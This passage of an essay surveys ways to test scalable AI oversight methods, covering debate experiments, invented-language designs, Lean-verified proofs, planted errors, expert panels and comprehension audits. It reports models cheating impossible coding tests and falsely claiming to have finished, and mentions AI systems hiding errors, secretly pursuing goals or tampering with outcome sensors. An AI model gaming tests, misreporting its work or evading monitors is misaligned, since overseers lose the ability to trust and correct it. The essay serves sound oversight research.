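| Hidden changes in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's success rate of 51.7% makes it look far safer than those games, but is little evidence that the judge can tell who is right.

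The numbers depend on straight lines fitted to models from 2025 or earlier, on ratings that partly measure which style people like, and on models that were only role-playing deception. People have no general rating, so nobody can place a human overseer on these lines. The approach is more useful than the estimates, because a team can run the same oversight method with five or six weak models of different strengths and plot the results. If the benefit shrinks steadily as the gap widens, success at a small gap is weak evidence that the method will work at a large one.

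### An invented language with some of the rules withheld

A team can also set both gaps directly by deciding how much each party gets to know. Suppose linguists invent a language with 100 rules and, like Camlang's designers, don't publish it. They give the model 70 of the rules and the overseers 20. Each item shows two versions of a sentence, and the task is to choose the correct one. People and models who know every rule that the choice depends on get it right, and the rest guess:

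> score = known + (1 − known) / 2

Here "known" is the share of items for which someone knows all the rules needed. The scores below assume that items draw on the rules at random and that everyone applies the rules they know without mistakes.

| Rules needed per item | Designers | Model | Overseers | Expert gap | Novice gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 60% | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 100% | 74% | 52% | 26 | 22 |
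| 3 | 100% | 67% | 50% | 33 | 17 |

Harder items widen the expert gap and narrow the novice gap. Taking rules away from the model has a similar effect. On items that need one rule, each rule removed adds half a point to the expert gap and subtracts half a point from the novice gap. Real designers would make some mistakes, so the team should measure their score instead of assuming 100%.

This simple version has a serious flaw if the overseers' 20 rules are all among the model's 70, because nobody taking part knows the other 30. Overseers might discover that the model is guessing, for instance by asking which rule it is using or by repeating the question. But they still wouldn't know the right answer, so no oversight method could close the wide expert gap.

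Using two models solves this problem. The team gives both models the same 40 rules, including the overseers' 20, and gives each model 30 more that the other doesn't have. For every one-rule item, at least one model then has the rule. Copying either model still scores 85%, but an overseer who could always tell which model was using a real rule would score 100%. The team could use this version to compare debate with disagreement resolution. Alternatively, the team could keep one model and let overseers answer "I don't know", to test whether they can tell when the model is guessing.

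A strong model may work out some of the missing rules from the example sentences for the rules it has, since those sentences also follow the rules it lacks. It may also know that languages which put the verb last usually put words like "in" and "on" after the noun. It can also compare test items, since the correct form of an ending will appear in many sentences and each wrong form in only a few. If the model infers 15 of its 30 missing rules, it scores 92.5% on one-rule items and the expert gap falls from 15 points to 7.5.

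To reduce this risk, the designers can withhold rules that are arbitrary, leave them out of the examples and start a new conversation for every item. They should also test the model on items that depend only on the withheld rules, where it should score about 50% if it has inferred none of them. A score of 65% would mean it has inferred about 30% of them, or nine rules.

Like hiding a document, this design creates a gap in information. A person who learned the missing rules could apply them as well as the model does. The design is useful because the team knows exactly what each party could have known, so it can tell whether an overseer corrected a mistake by questioning the models or by luck.

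### Whether the results carry over to people

The main objection to these substitutes is that they make the wrong kind of mistakes. A weak model may know an obscure fact but lose track of a simple argument, while a person may follow the argument but hold on to a false belief. A hurried expert overlooks things for lack of time, whereas a novice would not recognise them even with a whole day to look. An oversight method that corrects one kind of mistake may not correct the other.

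In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave human and AI judges the same task. The judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

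| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

A team that had piloted debate with Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemma as the judge would probably have dropped it, although it helped people. Comparing the models with people isn't quite fair, because most of the models already knew the answers and had little room to improve. But the result still depended on which model judged when Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold true or false beliefs, so that they too started at about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10 points, GPT-4o gained 7 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 2.

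The human result is also weaker than it appears. With about 90 judges, the margin of error on 57.6% is about 10 points, so people may have ended up no better than chance. Combining several people's answers, weighted by their confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of models combined in the same way did not improve significantly, even with seven members. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so combining their answers helps little.

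In at least one case, results from weak models did predict both what would help people and what would deceive them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model to write correct solutions that small models could check, and also wrong solutions that would fool them. As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the correct solutions and worse at checking the wrong ones. The time limit meant that these people were handicapped too, however.

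Bowman replied that artificial sandwiching is for pilots. He expected it to work for only some experiments, though he could not say exactly which, and his priority remained experiments with people. A team can try many designs on weak models in the time it takes to set up one human study, then confirm the promising ones with people. If a design used hurried experts, the team would confirm it with real novices.

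Carro and colleagues' results suggest two precautions. The team should use weak judges from several companies, because a single judge can give the wrong verdict. When it tests designs with people, it should also include one that did badly with the models, since otherwise it will never find out whether the pilot rejects good methods. If it tests three promising designs and one poor one with people, there are 24 possible rankings, so the result would exactly match the models' ranking by chance only about 4% of the time.

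## Scoring oversight when no human is better than the model

A sandwiching experiment needs a score that researchers can trust, and an expert who outperforms the model is only one way to get it. Researchers can also use five other references, each of which covers only some tasks: proofs and programs that a computer can check, outcomes that become known later, errors that the researchers planted, panels of experts with far more time and AI help than the overseers, and users' authority over what they want.

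Cotra's original proposal, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, ends with an appendix on what to do once models beat everyone at a fuzzy task such as picking stocks. Suppose a method has helped weaker people match stronger people's judgements in several domains and at several levels of ability. Cotra saw no particular reason why it would stop working when models moved from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. Researchers can test that assumption by scoring the results against a reference other than expert judgement.

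### Proofs that a computer can check

Suppose a model writes a long mathematical proof in ordinary prose, together with a formal version that the proof checker Lean can verify. People who could not follow the argument unaided see only the prose. They use the oversight method under test to decide whether the proof is correct and, if not, which step is the first error. Researchers then score their answers against the formal version.

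No mathematician has to be better than the model, because Lean checks hard proofs the same way as easy ones. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 has 17 million lines, according to a joint statement that *ProofVMM* (2026) cites, so nobody could check it by reading it.

Researchers can check programs by running them, but a program that passes its tests may still fail on other inputs. Models also exploit weak tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* reports that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. A team should keep some tests secret and generate new inputs after the model has submitted its program.

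Much of the material for an experiment on proofs already exists. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) had Claude models prove theorems in numbered steps, each with a sentence of prose and a matching Lean step. The models never saw Lean's response, so they could not repair their mistakes. Where Lean rejected a step, that step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect". This produced 10,634 proofs averaging 14 steps, and 40% of the proofs contained an error. On 200 further proofs, four commercial models labelled every step correctly only 72 to 80% of the time, which leaves room for oversight to help. However, the purpose was to train models that check proofs, and the paper gives no human scores.

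### How the hidden proof can mislead

Lean checks the formal proof, but the prose that accompanies it may make a different argument. In the Ramanujan Challenge, people submitted AI-assisted proofs in prose, often with code. According to *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), human evaluators found the prose correct in 52% of the entries with symbolic calculations, and in a smaller share of those with formal proofs.

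The formal version can also prove less than it appears to. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs Lean had compiled, because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Software can detect such placeholders, but it can't check whether a definition means what its author intended, so someone has to read the definitions and the theorem statement. In ten proofs OpenAI published in August 2026, the part a person must read makes up only 0.263% of the Lean text, according to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026). Reading it still takes an expert, because the files define the key notions themselves instead of using the definitions in Lean's standard library.

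Lean's rejections are less reliable than its approvals. A correct argument can fail because the model wrote poor Lean code. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) warns against treating a failed proof as evidence that the claim is false. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, marked 15 of 56 fully correct proofs as wrong or incomplete.

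Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 reread 99 of their proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only one of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. They then removed the proofs that had failed for reasons of formal language. They kept the two most common classes of mathematical error, but even there Claude judged 26 of 60 flagged steps to be sound. Claude may have missed some real errors, but mislabelled proofs could ruin an experiment. If a test had 100 proofs labelled sound and 100 labelled flawed, and 43 of those labelled flawed were actually sound, a perfect overseer would score only 78.5%.

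The team could avoid most of this problem by counting a step as flawed only if Lean has verified a counterexample, meaning a case in which everything before the step holds but the step doesn't. This rule would leave out steps that are true but badly justified, which mathematicians would have to judge.

People who know Lean should also compare the prose with the formal version. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), 14 reviewers who knew Lean rated how closely formal proofs followed 30 of Euclid's, step by step, without knowing which method had produced each version. Each proposition got about four reviews. But *Beyond Compilation* (2026) found at least three cases in which most human reviewers accepted a formal statement that Lean showed to be unfaithful to the original.

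With no expert score, the top of the scale becomes a perfect score:

> share recovered = (assisted − model) / (100% − model)

Here "model" is the accuracy of the best available model when it judges the proofs on its own. If it gets 80% right and assisted overseers get 85%, they recover a quarter of the gap between the model and a perfect score. If a perfect overseer could score only 95% because some labels are wrong, the same overseers recover a third.

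The hidden version also shows which kind of mistake an oversight method makes. Suppose overseers pick steps at random and ask the model to justify them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that each extra check raises the chance of catching a false claim, but also of rejecting a true one. If one step in 40 is wrong, ten random checks find it at most 25% of the time. If overseers also reject 2% of sound steps by mistake, they will reject 18% of sound proofs after ten checks.

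### Outcomes that arrive later

Researchers can eventually judge forecasts, investments, medical treatments and experiments by their results, and craft work such as welding by physical tests. Cotra suggested training one stock-picking model on feedback from analysts who have AI help, and another on actual prices over the following year. If the first does about as well as the second, the analysts' feedback has probably brought out most of what the model can do.

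Luck is the main problem, because a bad argument can lead to a correct forecast. Suppose overseers using one method forecast correctly 75% of the time, and those using another do so 65% of the time. On 20 independent questions, the worse method has about a 30% chance of scoring at least as well as the better one. A team therefore needs many unrelated questions.

Waiting is often unnecessary. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes using research published after a model's training data ends. Non-experts and AI agents would work on the same problem together, and researchers would compare their conclusion with the published one. More such research exists for older models. In the proof example, overseers could judge an older model's arguments for and against a conjecture that someone has since settled. The model must not have web access, and outside mathematics the team should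 prefer findings that others have replicated, since published results can be wrong.

Cotra considered outcomes acceptable in research as a way to check whether better human judgement is working. She didn't want to rely on them forever, because she expected that more capable AI systems could eventually tamper with the cameras and sensors people use to measure results.

### Planted errors

Researchers can also insert errors into work they trust and record their locations, as *FindTheFlaws* did with some of its mathematics and code. This works for data analyses, contracts and reports as well as proofs. In the proof example, the team would alter a step in a proof that Lean has accepted, then have Lean verify a counterexample to the new step.

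Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. If someone changes an inequality in step 12 but step 20 still relies on the old one, an overseer can notice the mismatch without understanding either step. The team can test for this by including errors that a model made on its own, like those in *LeanPRM*. If overseers catch 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, the planted ones are too easy.

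The trusted original may contain errors too. An overseer who finds one would appear to have raised a false alarm, so the team should investigate any objection that several overseers make independently. Planted errors can even help to estimate how many real ones remain:

> real errors in total ≈ real errors found / share of planted errors found

If overseers find 12 of 20 planted errors and 9 real ones, there are probably about 15 real errors, of which about 6 are still unfound. This estimate is too low if real errors are harder to find than planted ones.

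*Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests a tougher version for AI research, in which one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to catch them with AI help. This would show which kinds of error get past each method of review, though the errors an agent hides on purpose may differ from those it makes by mistake.

### Panels with more time and AI help

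When a task has no proof, outcome or trusted original to check against, a team can compare the overseers' judgments with those of a panel that works under much better conditions. For example, overseers might get an hour to judge a research plan, while five specialists get two weeks and the best AI tools.

Cotra proposed giving both groups the same kind of AI help. In her stock-picking example, ordinary people and top analysts would each use this help to train a model. If it works well enough, the two models should behave alike even though the analysts started out knowing more. But similar behaviour is only weak evidence that both groups are right, since the same assistant may have misled them in the same way.

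The panel should therefore use models from a different company and record its first verdicts before seeing any AI advice. The team can mix in items with known answers, such as proofs already checked in Lean, to find out how often the panel is wrong. It can also give a second panel twice as much time. If the extra time changes many verdicts, the first panel's aren't reliable enough to serve as a reference.

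Outside criticism can also correct a panel. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), OpenAI at first thought one of its attempts in an exercise called First Proof was likely to be correct, but reassessed it after outside criticism. In the hidden-proof experiment, a panel would be most useful for steps that are true but badly justified, because Lean can't settle those.

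### What the user wants

A model may know far more than its user about mathematics or software, but the user is still the authority on what they want. For example, only the mathematician who asked for a proof can say whether the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, from February 2026, tests whether a non-expert can guide a model as it writes the requirements document for a website. Each target document was generated by a language model from information about a real website. The user has the target, while the overseen model starts with only a short request from the user, such as one for a recipe-sharing site. The model divides the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. Users can also answer that they don't care or don't know. After each branch, the model summarises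 the user's preferences and revises the remaining questions. The score is the share of the target's requirements that the finished document meets.

The researchers compared this method on 37 websites with an ordinary conversation and with coding agents that asked no questions.

| Overseen model | Coding agent, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
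| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement, compares structured questions with ordinary conversation for Gemini. Compared with the coding agent, structured questions improved Gemini's score by 19% and Claude's by only two points. The 54% is also in some doubt, because Gemini's scores on the five parts of the document average 0.403 for conversation and 0.528 for structured questions, a 31% improvement. The overall scores may weight the parts differently.

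DeepSeek-R1 simulated most of the non-expert users, and another model applied the checklist of requirements. In a test on 272 samples, human annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. Where they agreed, the simulated user matched them 68% of the time. The researchers also hired one non-expert for ten cases. The documents came closer to the target as this person answered more questions, but there was no comparison with other methods.

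Nobody in the study wanted these websites, so the study measured how well the method recovers an assigned target. Real wishes are often vague at first, and the questions can shape them. In one conversation about a tool for monitoring websites, the hired user chose the option marked "recommended" for two of three questions. The resulting document left out the programming interface and the command-line tool that were included in the target.

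A better test would use people who need a website. They would write down their requirements in advance, then use two finished versions for a few weeks without knowing which method produced each. If they preferred a version that departed from their notes, they could say whether the questions had helped or steered them.

Users' authority doesn't extend to disagreements between people. One reader of Cotra's proposal asked what would count as success if the overseers opposed abortion and the experts supported abortion rights, a case where neither group's views could be the standard for judging the other's.

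### Whether checkable tasks are the right ones

The most serious objection to these substitutes is that they can't score the tasks people mainly want overseen. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is about "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Its main example is deciding, from a large body of research, whether the next AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. A proof checker can't answer that question, and waiting for the outcome could be catastrophic.

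Such a decision also differs in structure from a proof, where a reviewer can check each step separately and the conclusion holds if every step does. A safety assessment combines many uncertain findings that may share a hidden assumption. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be 20%. Overseers who are excellent at finding a bad step in a proof might miss the shared assumption.

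Training on human approval makes the problem worse, because the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. A model trained on results from the Lean proof checker may make quite different mistakes.

The hidden-proof experiment is still useful, though this argument limits what researchers can conclude from it. If overseers approve false proofs more often with a method than without it, researchers have good reason to distrust the method elsewhere. Success is weaker evidence, but it becomes stronger if the same methods also do best on planted errors in research papers and on research completed after the model was trained. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* itself recommends such research as a stand-in, along with tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. Researchers could also build test cases in which several findings share a known false assumption, a difficulty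 that the proof example leaves out.

### The objections from 2021

Cotra's proposal drew similar doubts from the start. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that any project that measures success entirely by human feedback is doomed, because it will produce work that looks good without being good. He added that such projects would probably have the most impressive demonstrations. He thought sandwiching addressed this problem, but only if training used no data from the experts. He gave an 80% chance that nobody would solve it in a way that works across domains without a major conceptual advance.

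Cotra agreed that a conceptual advance might be necessary, but she thought that attempting the problem could help produce one, and that too few people had tried for anyone to know how hard it was. By Wentworth's standard, a Lean proof is the safest of the references described here, and a user's immediate satisfaction is the riskiest.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was more concerned that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking. He preferred that researchers look for the medical knowledge inside the model rather than draw it out with better feedback. Cotra saw room for both, but doubted that tools for inspecting models would still work on one that used concepts people lack. She did suggest trying them on AlphaGo Zero, to see whether professional Go players could learn from it.

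Yudkowsky saw some value in checking a method with people who are harder to fool, provided that researchers don't try too many times or use too capable a system. He also wanted them to state the conditions under which a method had worked, for example that the system could not yet model human psychology in detail. Too many tries would also be a problem in the hidden-proof experiment, because a team that revises its method each time it sees Lean's scores may end up with one that suits only those proofs. It should hold back a final set of proofs for the last test.

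Evan Hubinger, then at the same institute, worried that making a model useful for a particular task would take a lot of engineering unrelated to alignment. He preferred that people work directly on getting models to answer honestly. Cotra replied that usefulness was only a sign that researchers had picked a hard enough task. She thought a project about honesty might drift towards correcting errors that people can already notice. Hubinger said this made him more convinced that her proposal was good.

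### Testing understanding instead of answers

Overseers can reach the right verdict without understanding why it is right, for instance by trusting a reliable model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) proposes testing overseers' understanding directly, out of concern that AI companies now produce more code and experiments than their staff can follow. In open-source AI projects, reviewers' comments per line of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026.

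In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer. For every important aspect, at least one of them must be able to explain what they did and why. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody fully can. The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and a failure blocks any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. If researchers don't understand a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, while if they don't understand 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance.

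The paper suggests that audits could also show whether people who use a scalable oversight method still understand the work. In the proof example, overseers would explain after their review, without AI help, why a certain step follows and which assumptions it needs. The hidden formal version can supply part of the answer key, because if Lean still accepts the proof after the team deletes an assumption, the proof didn't need that assumption.

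Nobody has tried comprehension audits at a leading AI company yet, and the grading standards are untested. The auditors must also know as much as subject experts, so when no human understands the work, an audit can reveal that lack of understanding but can't grade competing explanations. Experiments also need to measure accuracy, because an overseer may explain a proof fluently and still miss its one false step. Another may find that step through random checks without understanding the overall argument. Recording both comprehension and accuracy scores can distinguish these two overseers.
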